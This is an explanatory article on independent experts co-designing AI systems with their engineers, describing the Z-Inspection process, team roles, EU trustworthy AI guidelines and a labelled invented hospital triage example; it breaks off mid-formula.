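# Co-design of AI systems by independent experts and the original engineering team

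## What does it mean for outside experts to co-design an AI system with its engineers?

When independent experts co-design an AI system with its original engineering team, the engineers have already built a first version, and experts who had no part in building it help decide what it should become. Many of the published examples come from medicine. Engineers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence had a prototype meant to explain to dermatologists why a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) had judged a skin lesion the way it did. In three online workshops, 35 experts, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, discussed the prototype's aims with the engineers. They first asked whether there was a real need for such a system. An inspector could ask the same question after launch, but more work would be wasted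 if the answer were no.

### Co-design, outside experts and independence

The paper on that project, *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, takes its definition of co-design from Robertson and colleagues, who wrote about robots and autonomous systems in 2019. They define it as "collective creativity, applied across the whole span of a design process", with end users and other interested people taking part. They also wanted to include groups whom a product affects even if they never use it.

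A somewhat narrower meaning is useful for AI systems. Co-design is design work that the engineering team, meaning the people who made the first design and can alter it, shares with others. It begins while the system's purpose and form can still change, so experts who join when only the wording of the user manual is still open are not co-designing.

An outside expert is someone who reviews or helps shape an AI system but did not build it and is not employed by its maker. The expertise need not be technical, so a dermatologist who has never written code qualifies, as does a data protection lawyer.

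Outside experts are not necessarily independent. The most explicit test of independence comes from the founders of Z-Inspection, a published process in which an interdisciplinary team assesses or co-designs an AI system with its owners. The Frankfurt Big Data Lab's *Z-inspection*, an early statement of the idea, treated independence as the absence of direct or indirect conflicts of interest. Inspectors could not go ahead if they had a conflicting interest in the organisation under examination, or if their team failed a check of its own likely biases. If they had ties to the vendor of a software tool, the inspection could proceed with restrictions on the use of that tool.

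The rule can be hard to apply because the academic world is small. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes joint work on a tool that shows which genes drive a person's estimated genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. Researchers at the Graduate School of Data Science of Seoul National University built the tool. Five of the paper's sixteen authors list the same school as their affiliation, including Roberto Zicari, the founder of Z-Inspection. Some overlap is expected, since co-design requires the builders to take part, but a strict reading of the founders' own rule would call for examining the shared affiliation before the work began. Independence is probably best treated as a matter of degree that depends on who employs the expert, who pays for the work, what the expert stands to gain from a favourable verdict, and whether the expert helped with the original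 design.

### Neighbouring arrangements

Companies can also get ethical or critical advice from an in-house ethics team, which can know the firm far better than an outsider but is paid by the firm whose plans it questions. Bürger, Amann and colleagues (2024), in *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare*, warn of the power imbalance this creates when money is at stake, and point to a large technology company's dismissal of a well-known ethicist. They also describe "embedded ethics", in which philosophers often join the software team and ethical work continues throughout development. This is close to co-design, except that the philosopher is a member of the team rather than an outside expert.

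In co-design, the engineers who must change the system take part in the discussion, so the outside experts cannot work at a distance from them. An audit of a finished system tends to limit the builders' involvement. Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, a case description on a European Commission website, describes the assessment of an AI system used in the Dutch province of Friesland to monitor nature reserves from satellite images. The private company that developed the system contributed only through targeted interviews, to protect the independence of the assessment. The Z-Inspection® Initiative (2024) calls the assessment of a finished system "post hoc" and co-design "ante hoc".

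User participation also differs from expert co-design, because users and patients contribute knowledge of their own lives and nobody asks them to weigh the statistics. Expert co-design can proceed without them, and in the skin-lesion project it largely did. Three experts on the team represented the patient's view, including a journalist who had undergone skin checks for his own research, but no patient groups took part at that stage. The team recommended focus groups with real patients later in the design. The absence of patient groups was a gap under the definition that the project had borrowed from Robertson and colleagues.

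The table gives the usual form of each arrangement. Real projects stray from it.

| Arrangement | When the outsiders arrive | What they can see | Advise or decide | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design with outside experts | While purpose and form can still change | The prototype, its data and the evidence for it, within limits agreed at the start | Advise; the engineering team and its managers decide | In Z-Inspection, nobody: experts volunteer or count it as research |
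| In-house ethics team | No outsiders; staff may join at any stage | Internal material, as far as the employer allows | Mostly advise, within the company's hierarchy | The company, through salaries |
| After-the-fact audit | Once the system exists, often once it is in use | Documents, test results, interviews with the developer | Judge and recommend | Varies: the audited organisation, a public body or the auditors themselves |
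| User participation | Anywhere from first sketch to final trial | Mostly the parts that they would use | Advise on needs and ease of use | Usually the project |

No one enforces how these labels are used. *Auditing of AI* (2024), an overview of the field, lists Z-Inspection among auditing procedures and adds that well-established standards for AI auditing have yet to emerge. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes an earlier Z-Inspection case, on software that helps recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls, as a "self-assessment conducted jointly by a team of independent experts". Taken literally, that phrase contradicts itself, and it makes sense only because the system's owners took part in the assessment. The four questions at the head of the table are therefore a better guide to what happened than the name on a report.

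### Where the explicit form came from

In 2019 a group of computer scientists around Zicari, then at Goethe University Frankfurt, tried to apply the European Union's new ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI to a real system. Their first case came from cardiology. They could assess a system's technical properties, but they could not judge whether it made medical sense and were poorly equipped to recognise the ethical dilemmas behind the faults they found. So they looked for people with that expertise. The lab's early team list names six people from the lab and five from two heart research and cardiology institutions in Berlin, a Danish centre for applied ethics, Intel and IBM.

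The group built a procedure around this wider team for gathering information, bringing in new members and identifying ethical problems. Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Z-Inspection®* as a novel process, based on applied ethics, for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its three phases are set-up, assess and resolve.

The initiative's first two medical cases, the cardiology system and the emergency-call software, were already in use when the experts arrived. The skin-lesion system was still a prototype, and its makers had not yet decided who would use it. With that case, the inspection method also became a design method, though its name stayed the same. According to Interoperable Europe, the network now has more than 100 experts and over 80 affiliated institutions and laboratories across 40 countries. The experts charge no fee for assessments, and the owners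 of the systems they assess do not fund the initiative.

### The European guidelines

This work started with the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members the Commission appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Under the guidelines, a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covers the social setting as well as the technology.

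This is based on four principles. Respect for human autonomy means people can still decide for themselves. Prevention of harm covers harm to body, mind and dignity. Fairness concerns who gets the benefits, who bears the burdens, and whether people can contest a decision. Explicability means people can find out what a system is for and how it produces its results.

Principles this general do not tell an engineer what to do on Monday morning, so the group derived seven requirements from them:

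1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions of their own, and a human can supervise the system or step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system gives accurate and repeatable results, withstands attacks and has a fallback plan for failures.
3. Privacy and data governance: the makers protect personal data, look after its quality and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: others can trace how the system came about and how it reaches a result, and people know that they are dealing with an AI and what its limits are.
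5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, people with disabilities can use it, and those whom it affects have a part in its development.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the makers consider the effects on society, democracy, the environment and future generations.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the system and its results, auditors can examine it, and people whom it harms have a way to seek redress.

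The founders of Z-Inspection considered the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI comprehensive but proposed two more, which are to check whether the surrounding institutions respect democratic values and to avoid concentrating power.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* describes the seven principles as non-binding, alongside the legal duties that the Act creates. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of the Z-Inspection Initiative, argue in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* that lawyers and developers can still use the principles to interpret the Act's provisions.

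### The charge of vagueness

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped write the guidelines and was one of their sharpest critics. According to Bürger and colleagues, he was one of only four ethicists in the expert group. In an April 2019 article, extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

Metzinger has several independent objections to the guidelines. He rejects the phrase "trustworthy AI" because he thinks only people can deserve trust, and that a company with bad intentions will do more damage with reliable technology than without it. He also objects to who took part. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* quotes him calling the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He objects to omissions as well. According to AlgorithmWatch's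 *No red lines*, all that remained of the long-term risks of AI in the final text was a hint in a footnote, after some members had threatened to withdraw. He uses the term "ethics washing" for the wider practice of companies keeping an ethical debate going in order to delay or prevent laws. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

Users of Z-Inspection concede that the guidelines are vague, though it is hard to establish from outside whether the vagueness was deliberate. The skin-lesion team listed three practical weaknesses: the guidelines are not tailored to any field, they amount to a static checklist with no specific help during design, and no best practices exist to show how to carry them out. Bürger and colleagues give the example of engineers who want to make a medical system "fair". These engineers can choose among more than twenty mathematical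 measures of fairness, some of which conflict, and the principle of fairness does not determine which to use.

The expert group's own remedy was the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a questionnaire published in July 2020 that developers fill in themselves. It does not include validation of their answers. Its questions are also so general that they may not fit the system being assessed. For example, many of the robustness questions concern cyberattacks, and the Z-Inspection teams encountered them when assessing devices with no internet connection.

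Z-Inspection instead interprets the requirements afresh for each system. Beuthan and colleagues call the core of co-design "a cross-disciplinary conversation", which can raise considerations that a checklist written in Brussels in 2019 could not have fully covered. Discussing accuracy, for example, can lead doctors and engineers to ask for whom a system should be accurate, for what purpose and under which assumptions. In Friesland, experts assessing a program that analyses satellite pictures of heathland noticed that its results could lead to stricter regulation and so limit farmers' autonomy. The Seoul team added Korean law and a human rights assessment from the Council of Europe to the European framework.

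The guidelines remain vague, and the people involved decide what they mean for a particular system. A different group might decide differently. Interoperable Europe lists this among the method's challenges, since experts use their own judgement to choose and rank the issues, and some ethical questions may get too little attention. The process also doesn't meet Metzinger's other objections, because it is voluntary, its recommendations aren't binding, and it sets no red lines. Bürger and colleagues consider it a sound way to use the guidelines, but they fear that less scrupulous companies will claim credit for using such methods without doing the work.

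Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, now use a related arrangement. Outside evaluators shape the safety tests and the company's written argument about the dangers of its models much more than they shape the product. This emphasis makes sense because a general-purpose model has millions of uses, so the more urgent questions are what harm it could do and how anyone would find out in time. Outsiders can more sensibly ask whether a product should exist in its proposed form when it has an intended user and setting, as a tool for dermatologists does.

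## Who takes part, and what does each side contribute?

Deciding whether an AI tool should exist in its proposed form requires knowledge of its field as much as of engineering and law, and nobody knows all three well. By 2023 the people who run Z-Inspection had applied it to four medical systems and one environmental system. From that experience they listed eight roles that an assessment team should fill.

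### The eight roles

The team lead coordinates the work and manages the reports. Specialists tend to concentrate on their own field, so the lead is well placed to notice when two groups disagree or nobody has covered a subject. The lead also has to keep disagreements from becoming contests. The rapporteur takes the minutes, organises meetings with the system's owners and keeps the owners' documents in order. Because the rapporteur has the full record, they can most easily notice when a question has gone unanswered or the owners have changed their description of the system.

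Domain experts check whether the AI is solving a real and well-stated problem. The province of Friesland wanted to estimate nitrogen in the soil from the spread of two grass species. According to Interoperable Europe, the ecological group found that the model underestimated the spread of grass and doubted that two indicator species were enough. Z-Inspection's users recommend several domain experts, because members of the same profession notice different things. A general physician and a dermatologist may want different things from a program, and doctors who treat different populations can spot different gaps.

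Technical experts judge the data, the program and the tests. In Friesland, the technical group concluded that the system was not ready for use, even though its maps were 80% accurate, compared with 65% for maps made by people, the existing method. The training data were too limited, and checks against conditions on the ground took place only once every 12 years, too rarely to show how reliable the system was.

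Legal experts give early warning of problems with liability, privacy and discrimination. Ideally they know the law of the particular field as well as data protection and human rights. Beuthan and colleagues describe a typical difficulty with the Seoul diabetes tool. One organisation may collect the genetic data, another may supply the tool and a third may treat the patient, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for an error.

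Ethicists help the rest of the team recognise when a technical or medical problem is also a conflict between values. The Z-Inspection® Initiative describes them as "advisors", although an ethicist with practical experience in medicine, for example, can lead the search for such conflicts. In Seoul, the ethics group asked when a doctor should tell a patient about a genetic risk. The risk rises gradually, so no particular score marks the point at which the patient needs to know.

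The last two roles are representatives of end users and of affected people. End users can tell whether a system would fit into their working day. Affected people live with its results even if they never use it, and they may know of consequences that its users never see. In medicine, the user is often a doctor and the affected person a patient. Z-Inspection teams could often put end users and domain experts in the same group, because specialists were the intended users.

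The model team has fifteen members. The team for the Seoul diabetes tool also had fifteen members, but they were distributed differently.

| Role | Model team | Seoul team |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | 1 |
| Rapporteur | 1 | None named |
| Use-case owners | 2 | 2, both in the medical group |
| Domain experts | 3 | 3 others in the medical group |
| Technical experts | 3 | 2 |
| Ethicists and legal experts | 2 of each | 7, in a group for ethics, law and human rights |
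| Representative of end users | 1 | None named |
| Representative of affected people | None | None named |

The eight roles include affected people but not the system's owners, yet the model team includes two people from the owners and has no place for affected people.

Z-Inspection's users also acknowledge that their earlier teams had no specialists in human behaviour or interface design, although several of the problems they found concerned how people would use the system. Those teams had too few qualified volunteers to review code or deliberately attack a system to find weaknesses, which shows that even a broad panel can leave important technical work undone.

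### What only the builders can supply

Much of what outside experts need to know must come from the use-case owner, the organisation or team responsible for developing or deploying the system. The engineering team knows where the data came from. The Seoul engineers had used Korean and Japanese genetic databases, and had checked the results on East Asian participants in a British database. From this, the medical group worked out that the scores might mislead patients of other ancestries and that, even within East Asia, people who join research databases may have better access to care than ordinary patients.

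Engineers also know which designs they tried and dropped. A prototype rarely shows this, so outsiders can spend meetings on ideas that have already failed. The engineers are also usually the ones who can test ideas they haven't tried. The Seoul medical group was concerned that the tool might use more of a person's genome than it needed, and suggested comparing its accuracy with smaller and larger amounts of genetic data.

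Doctors need to hear about a system's known limits before they use it. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía et al., 2025) reports on a two-day workshop of 14 academic experts in Berlin. The participants thought that doctors needed to know what data the developers had used, how accurate the tool was, and how uncertain its results were. They thought a detailed account of its inner workings was less important. For example, a breast-screening system trained mainly on data from older women with low-density breasts may perform worse on younger women with dense breasts, and a doctor cannot tell this from the result on the screen.

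The owner also has to state the intended use, which can be hard. The Seoul project listed several possible uses, such as discussing a patient's risk or planning more frequent check-ups, but the medical group still found the tool's clinical role unclear. It wanted to know who would use the tool, at what point in a patient's care, and for which decisions. It warned that without answers, the tool could become an attractive picture that didn't inform any decision.

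The owner's account needs checking, however. Teams using Z-Inspection noticed that owners tended to control the description of how people would use a system, even when they had no experience of its wider effects. These teams therefore ask owners for precise statements that evidence can support or contradict.

Only the engineering team and its managers can change the design. Engineers may be able to rewrite an interface on their own, but a manager usually decides whether to delay a launch or pay for another study. If only engineers attend, the group may agree on changes that nobody present can authorise. In Friesland, the province was responsible for the system but a private company had developed it, so authority and knowledge were split between them.

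### Team size and late arrivals

Z-Inspection's users found that teams of 10 to 20 experts worked best. Smaller teams are likely to lack expertise in a relevant field. In larger teams, members' knowledge overlaps and coordination takes up more of their time.

They had seen the second problem in a project on software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients. More than 40 experts worked in parallel groups and identified over 50 issues. Many of these overlapped, but each group had used the language of its own field, so the duplicates were hard to find. The team tried sorting the issues by the EU's seven requirements, but this failed because different groups had assigned similar issues to different requirements. No one could keep track of the whole list. The team then built a program that clustered descriptions with similar meanings, and members agreed on a final list through discussion.

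The recommended range is a rule of thumb based on a handful of projects. Nobody compared teams of different sizes on the same system, and the COVID-19 project was among the most complex the network had taken on, so team size may not explain all of its difficulties. Still, the advice fits a common experience of committees and comes from people who had worked in both small and large teams.

A team of the right size can still be short of time. The seven-member Seoul ethics and law group had limited expert time, so it used AI to draft answers to part of the Council of Europe human rights assessment. The drafts raised some considerations that the group had not discussed, but parts of them were too general or fitted the case poorly. The experts had to do substantial work to check and refine the drafts.

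Newcomers who joined a team late could upset the balance of viewpoints and disrupt the work, so Z-Inspection's users advise limiting additions once all the relevant fields have an expert, unless the team discovers that it lacks some necessary knowledge. In Seoul, an official from the Council of Europe joined 18 days after the project's kick-off meeting, and the team later piloted the Council's human rights assessment. Beuthan and colleagues report no disruption, perhaps because the working groups had barely started.

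### Who stays out

Z-Inspection teams choose people mainly for their expertise. Availability and enthusiasm matter, but they should not be the main reasons for inviting someone.

The strictest rule on conflicts of interest concerns outside vendors. If an owner bought all or part of a system from another company, that company cannot join the assessment team, and the owner must declare that it has no ties to the vendor that could create a conflict of interest. In some cases, the vendor and the team also communicate only through the owner.

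The network adopted these rules mainly because of one assessment in which the AI system was already on sale. The original developers had a commercial interest in the result and were concerned about their intellectual property. The team decided that this conflict was too great for the developers to take part.

The rule has a drawback, because the vendor may be the only party that knows how the system works. If every question passes through the customer, answers may arrive late or lose important detail. The interviews with the private developer in Friesland were a compromise.

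Co-design cannot exclude the builders in this way. In Seoul, two of the five people in the medical group had created the tool. The group first held several meetings with the development team to clarify the tool's purpose and assumptions, then held separate meetings only for assessment. This separation seems a sensible compromise, although it matters who attends the assessment meetings.

### One ethicist who stays for months

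Embedded ethics is an alternative to a visiting panel in which an ethicist works alongside the developers for months or years. Bleher and Braun (2023) note in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* that people also use the term for ethics lessons given to engineers.

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, call a dedicated ethicist, or a team of them, the "gold standard". Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, who spent several years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering laboratory, where she attended regular lab meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-authored papers with the scientists. If a project cannot afford this, an ethicist who works elsewhere can join its meetings on a fixed schedule. McLennan and colleagues insist on the schedule because developers who call an ethicist only when they see a problem won't ask about the problems they don't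 recognise. They also want the project team to agree at the start on who makes the final decisions and how to handle disagreements.

One precedent for this arrangement is the Center for Neurotechnology, which had a dedicated ethics team within its research programme for ten years (*A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, 2026).

McLennan's group in Munich has since tried the approach. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven of the group's projects since 2019, including work on skin disease, care robots and brain implants. In the implant project, an embedded researcher observed how neuroscientists dealt with their patients and found that the neuroscientists had not fully thought through what would happen when a clinical trial ended, including who would maintain the implants. The group concluded that such trials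 needed exit plans and identified who should help write them.

In another project, embedded researchers and engineers tested software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They found that the gap in the software's performance between men and women was wider among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. Checking sex and age separately could have missed this.

Colleagues did not always understand the embedded researchers' role, and engineers often hoped they would act as an ethics board and judge whether the engineers' research was acceptable. In interviews, people sometimes left things out because they assumed a colleague already knew them, or because they were uncomfortable sharing them with someone they worked with. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, which many projects cannot afford, and suggest that those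 with less money choose particular phases for the work. Their account comes from the embedded researchers themselves, so it is better evidence of what the method can uncover than of how often it improves a product.

An embedded ethicist can follow a system's development more continuously than a visiting panel can. Developers make many small decisions between formal reviews, and an ethicist who attends their weekly meetings can question a choice before other work depends on it. A panel sees the system at intervals and relies on the engineers to say what has changed.

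The panel has broader expertise. One ethicist is unlikely to know whether two grass species are enough to indicate nitrogen, or whether a genetic score would change a doctor's treatment. Embedded researchers can bring in this knowledge through interviews and workshops, but they first have to realise that they need it. Panel members can raise such problems without being asked.

It is harder to judge how closely independent experts should work with the project. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), a review by ethicists embedded in a European cancer project called 4D PICTURE, warns that ethicists who work close to daily research may not ask fundamental questions. It gives the example of the growing influence of large technology companies on health care, which no single project has to confront. The review still favours embedding for now, because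 general principles for medical AI already exist and the hard part is applying them. That is a good argument when a project's purpose is sound, but people who have not spent a year helping the project succeed may find it easier to question its purpose. A project with enough money could include an ethicist in regular meetings and also consult an outside panel when the design might change direction.

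### The people most often missing

Patients and other people affected by a system are the group most often missing. Some Z-Inspection health cases included patient representatives, but the network's users say future teams would benefit from including them. The users also say they are still learning how to involve affected people.

Experts can speak for patients on some matters. A doctor who has treated thousands of people knows more about the range of their reactions than any one patient does. Some harms are also invisible to the people who suffer them. An older woman whose X-ray the software misread could not have known that it performed worse for women her age, because finding that out took a statistical comparison.

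Experts are less reliable on what patients want. The Seoul technical group assumed that patients would receive their results only through doctors. It recognised that some might want to see the raw output, which could both inform and harm them. The experts could describe this conflict but had no evidence about which option patients would choose. The Berlin workshop had a similar limitation because all 14 participants were academics. They suggested that patients may rely more on their doctor's judgement than on an explanation of the AI, which is plausible.

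People outside the expert group can also contribute design ideas. Willem and colleagues showed nursing students scenarios for robots that would assist older people. The students had no experience with robotics, but they proposed uses for the robots that the research team had not considered. The researchers later brought nurses and engineers together in workshops.

The patients who are easiest to recruit may not be typical, so adding one patient to a panel is not enough. Goisauf and colleagues warn that developers who consult only highly educated people comfortable with technology may build tools that others cannot use. They recommend involving patients from the design phase onwards and making a particular effort to include vulnerable groups and minorities.

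A team may also need time to discover who is affected. The possible effect on farmers in Friesland emerged from the assessment itself, and Interoperable Europe mentions no farmers among the participants. Adding members halfway through can unsettle the work, so a team could instead consult a newly identified group through interviews or focus groups, as the Munich researchers did, without changing the panel. The Z-Inspection® Initiative's set-up questions also cover which stakeholders a team has left out and why. If the team answers honestly, readers of the final report can at least see whose views the experts had to guess.

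## How does a joint review run, step by step?

A Z-Inspection team first agrees on the terms of the review (set-up). It then looks for problems and tests the owners' claims about their system (assess), and recommends what to do (resolve). The team can return to an earlier step when it learns something new, and it keeps a log throughout. For the COVID-19 X-ray software, the log was a shared online document that members updated and commented on.

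The following example is invented, including its figures. Suppose a city hospital has a prototype for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Nurses in the emergency department currently judge urgency themselves. The prototype reads a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, along with the nurse's typed note, and flags patients likely to need intensive care within 24 hours. The hospital's engineers trained it on records of past visits, and no nurse has used it yet.

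### Set-up

The outside experts and the owners first establish who asked for the review, whether it is legal, who will be left out, what will happen to the results, and whether another team might review the system again later. They also declare conflicts of interest and agree on how to protect the owner's intellectual property, which may mean non-disclosure agreements and limits on publication. Z-Inspection's users found that settling these preconditions early gave both sides realistic expectations and helped them see which experts they needed.

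At the invented hospital, the experts ask who requested the review and learn the IT department did. Nobody had consulted the triage nurses, so the team invites one to join. The managers say they will use the results to decide whether to start a trial in the spring.

Next, the two sides agree on what the review will cover. They consider the people and institutions around the model as well as the model itself, because a model that works well on a computer can work badly in a waiting room. The team can't examine everything, so it should state what it leaves out. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) leaves out legal issues, although four legal experts took part in the COVID-19 review. Z-Inspection's users think that owners accept a wide scope more readily because a Z-Inspection review is voluntary and its advice isn't binding.

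The hospital's engineers list the parts of their software and the sources of their data. The experts want to include the nurses' work and the queue for a doctor, and both sides agree to exclude the ambulance service. They write all this down, together with the preconditions, and the managers approve it.

### Socio-technical scenarios

The assess phase starts with socio-technical scenarios, which are written accounts of who would use the system, on whom, where and with what expected results. The owners present the system in several workshops, where the experts ask questions. Someone writes a summary under fixed headings, such as the system's aim, the people involved and what they expect, the working process and the technology. The experts then reread the material and add more questions to the document for the owners to answer.

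The COVID-19 team sorted the people and organisations involved by how directly the system affected them. Patients and radiologists were primary actors. The companies that supplied the hospital's imaging software were secondary actors, because they helped connect the system but did not use it in their own work. The university was a tertiary actor, because it might gain in reputation.

That team also described three uses. The hospital was already trying out the software as a second opinion for its radiologists. In future, doctors elsewhere might upload X-rays to a website, or researchers might use the software to score large archives of old images. The risks differ because a radiologist can check a doubtful score against the X-ray, but a doctor who uses the website because there is no radiologist nearby may not be able to.

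In the triage case, the engineers describe a nurse who sees a flag and calls a doctor. The nurse on the team points out that at night the whole department has one doctor, who is often busy. The team writes a second scenario in which a flag appears and nobody can come. An ethicist suggests a third, in which managers use the flags to justify employing fewer triage nurses. The engineers did not intend this, but nothing in their design would prevent it. The resulting document contains all three scenarios and the engineers' answers to questions about them.

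### Claims, arguments and evidence

Beuthan and colleagues describe how the Seoul team assessed the claims made for the initial design of the diabetes tool. The developers had listed several benefits, including better communication between patients and medical professionals. When the working groups looked for evidence of this benefit, they found that nobody had tested it in practice or collected feedback from users.

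Z-Inspection teams ask owners for precise statements, called verifiable claims. Writing them often requires the team to agree on what words mean, because a technical term in one field may be an everyday word in another.

For complicated claims, Z-Inspection's users recommend a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The claim is what the owner wants others to believe. The evidence is the facts offered to support it, such as test results. The argument is the reason those facts, if true, would establish the claim. The team breaks a large claim into smaller ones until it can check each one directly.

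The hospital's engineers first say that their model "makes triage safer". An emergency doctor on the team asks what they mean by "safer", and safer than what. After some discussion they write a more precise claim: if nurses see the model's flags, patients who need intensive care within 24 hours will reach a doctor sooner than they do now, whatever their age.

The engineers have tested the model on records of 10,000 past visits not used in training. In 200 of these, the patient needed intensive care within 24 hours. The model flagged 180 of the 200, while the nurses on duty had marked 160 as urgent. At a technical expert's request, the engineers also break down the results by age. The team then divides the claim into four parts.

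| Part of the claim | Evidence | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises patients who will need intensive care | It flagged 180 of 200; nurses had marked 160 as urgent | All the records come from one hospital |
| It is at least as good as nurses at every age | Under 75, it found 116 of 120 and nurses found 88. At 75 and over, it found 64 of 80 and nurses found 72 | The results for older patients count against the claim, although 80 is a small number |
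| Nurses will act on the flags | None | The model also flagged 900 patients who did not need intensive care, so five in six flags were false alarms |
| A doctor will then come sooner | The staff timetable | Only one doctor works at night |

The argument connecting these parts is that a patient will reach a doctor sooner if the model recognises the danger, the nurse responds to the flag and a doctor is free. All three are necessary, so a good result in the first row can't make up for missing evidence in the third.

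The experts can also question the argument itself. When a flagged patient moves up the queue, someone else waits longer, and that person might be a seriously ill patient the model missed. The team adds a fifth part to the claim, that patients without a flag will not wait dangerously long, and the engineers have no evidence for that part.

This step produces the table with its fifth row. The table shows the engineers what to study next. They had planned to spend the following months making the model more accurate, but they would learn more by watching nurses use the prototype.

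Experts sometimes disagree about what the evidence shows, and both sides may cite peer-reviewed research. Z-Inspection's users advise recording both views. The disagreement itself may be useful to the system's owners. In the skin-lesion project, it led them to reconsider the system's main goal.

### Separate reports

In the earliest assessments, a mixed group of specialists described the problems together. As the teams grew, Z-Inspection's users found it better to form working groups of people with similar backgrounds, so that radiologists, for example, could talk to each other without explaining every term.

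Each group studies the scenarios and writes a preliminary report without consulting the others. This keeps a confident doctor or engineer from deciding what everyone else will look for. The whole team then reads and comments on the preliminary reports, and each group revises its own. The engineers answer questions throughout. Z-Inspection's users recommend involving the owners early in this step, partly so that important evidence doesn't arrive when the assessment is nearly over.

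The final reports list issues in each group's own words. The Seoul medical group described each problem, explained why it mattered and suggested a way to reduce it. One problem was that the tool's medical purpose was unclear, so the group suggested writing out possible uses and consulting diabetes specialists and primary care doctors.

At the invented hospital, the three groups write four entries about two problems. The clinical group writes that "nurses will stop listening to the alarms". The technical group describes the same problem as "low precision", which means that only a small share of the flags are correct. It also reports "unequal recall", which means that the model finds a smaller share of the seriously ill patients in one age group than in another. The ethics group describes this second problem as "the frail are worse served".

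### Tensions

Some issues are simple faults, such as a missing test, while others are tensions. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) define tensions as conflicts between important values or goals where it appears necessary to give up one to achieve the other. They argue that general principles help little with tensions because people can agree on every principle and still not know what to do when two of them conflict. Their example is a British parliamentary committee's statement that no AI with a substantial impact on someone's life should be used unless it can fully explain its decisions. This rule could keep doctors from using a program that diagnoses a disease better than they can.

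Many team members have no training in ethics, so Z-Inspection teams give them a catalogue of common tensions. It comes from a longer report that Whittlestone and others wrote for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research:

- Accuracy and fairness: the system that is most accurate on average may discriminate against a minority.
- Accuracy and explainability: the most accurate methods may be too complex for their users, or even their developers, to understand fully.
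- Privacy and transparency: protecting personal data or trade secrets may prevent a satisfactory account of how a system works.
- Quality of services and privacy: services that fit people's needs better may require more of their data.
- Personalisation and solidarity: if insurers can predict each person's needs, healthy people may see less reason to support the sick.
- Convenience and dignity: automation can save effort but weaken skills that people value.
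- Efficiency and safety or sustainability: fast progress may leave too little time to make a system reliable.
- Satisfaction of preferences and equality: new technology can give many people what they want while making others poorer or excluding them.

The catalogue of tensions isn't complete, and the report suggests looking for more by comparing winners with losers, short-term effects with long-term ones, and local effects with global ones.

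The triage model has a tension between accuracy and fairness. It finds 20 more seriously ill patients than the nurses do, but eight fewer among those aged 75 and over. There is also a tension between the short term and the long term. The flags may help nurses now, but after some years of relying on them, nurses may become worse at noticing patients the model misses. The experts add both tensions to their reports, and the engineers check the figures.

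### Mapping

Up to this point, the groups have described issues in their own words. In the next step, called mapping, they use a template known as a rubric to assign each issue to the European guidelines. This gives the groups a common vocabulary and helps a doctor or engineer explain why, for example, a gap in the data is also an ethical problem.

An issue could go under one of the guidelines' four principles, one of their seven requirements, or one of the sub-requirements, of which Beuthan and colleagues list 23.

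Z-Inspection's users found the principles too coarse. In the triage case, false alarms, missed patients and stolen medical records would all fall under prevention of harm, so grouping them that way would not make the list easier to use. The sub-requirements were too fine because they offered too many plausible choices. The model's weaker results for older patients could count as a problem of accuracy, data quality or unfair bias, so two groups could easily file the same fault in different places. The seven requirements were a workable compromise.

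This is a practical finding, and other teams need not follow it. The Seoul team, which was much smaller than the COVID-19 team, did use the sub-requirements in its tables.

Allahabadi and colleagues describe how one group of healthcare ethicists mapped issues to principles and requirements. At their first meeting they listed the issues as keywords and divided them up, and each member wrote descriptions of a few. At the second meeting they mapped only a couple of issues because they had to discuss what the principles and requirements meant, which also changed how they understood the issues. Each member then mapped their own share, and by the third meeting the group seemed to have reached a common understanding.

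At the invented hospital, the technical group assigns "unequal recall" to technical robustness and safety, and the ethics group assigns "the frail are worse served" to diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Both choices are reasonable. The engineers mainly correct misunderstandings about the model. Each group now has a list of issues, each matched to one or more requirements.

### Merging the lists

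The team then merges these lists into one. Members from the different groups, called mappers, look for entries that describe the same problem. If there are fewer than about ten issues, they can do this by hand.

The COVID-19 review had seven mappers and far more material. The people who built its text-clustering program counted 58 issues written by 51 experts in six groups, with 23 of the issues coming from the technical group. Sorting the issues by requirement had already failed, so the mappers turned to the program.

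The program used a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The network's training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If A and B are the lists for two issues, the program calculates their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

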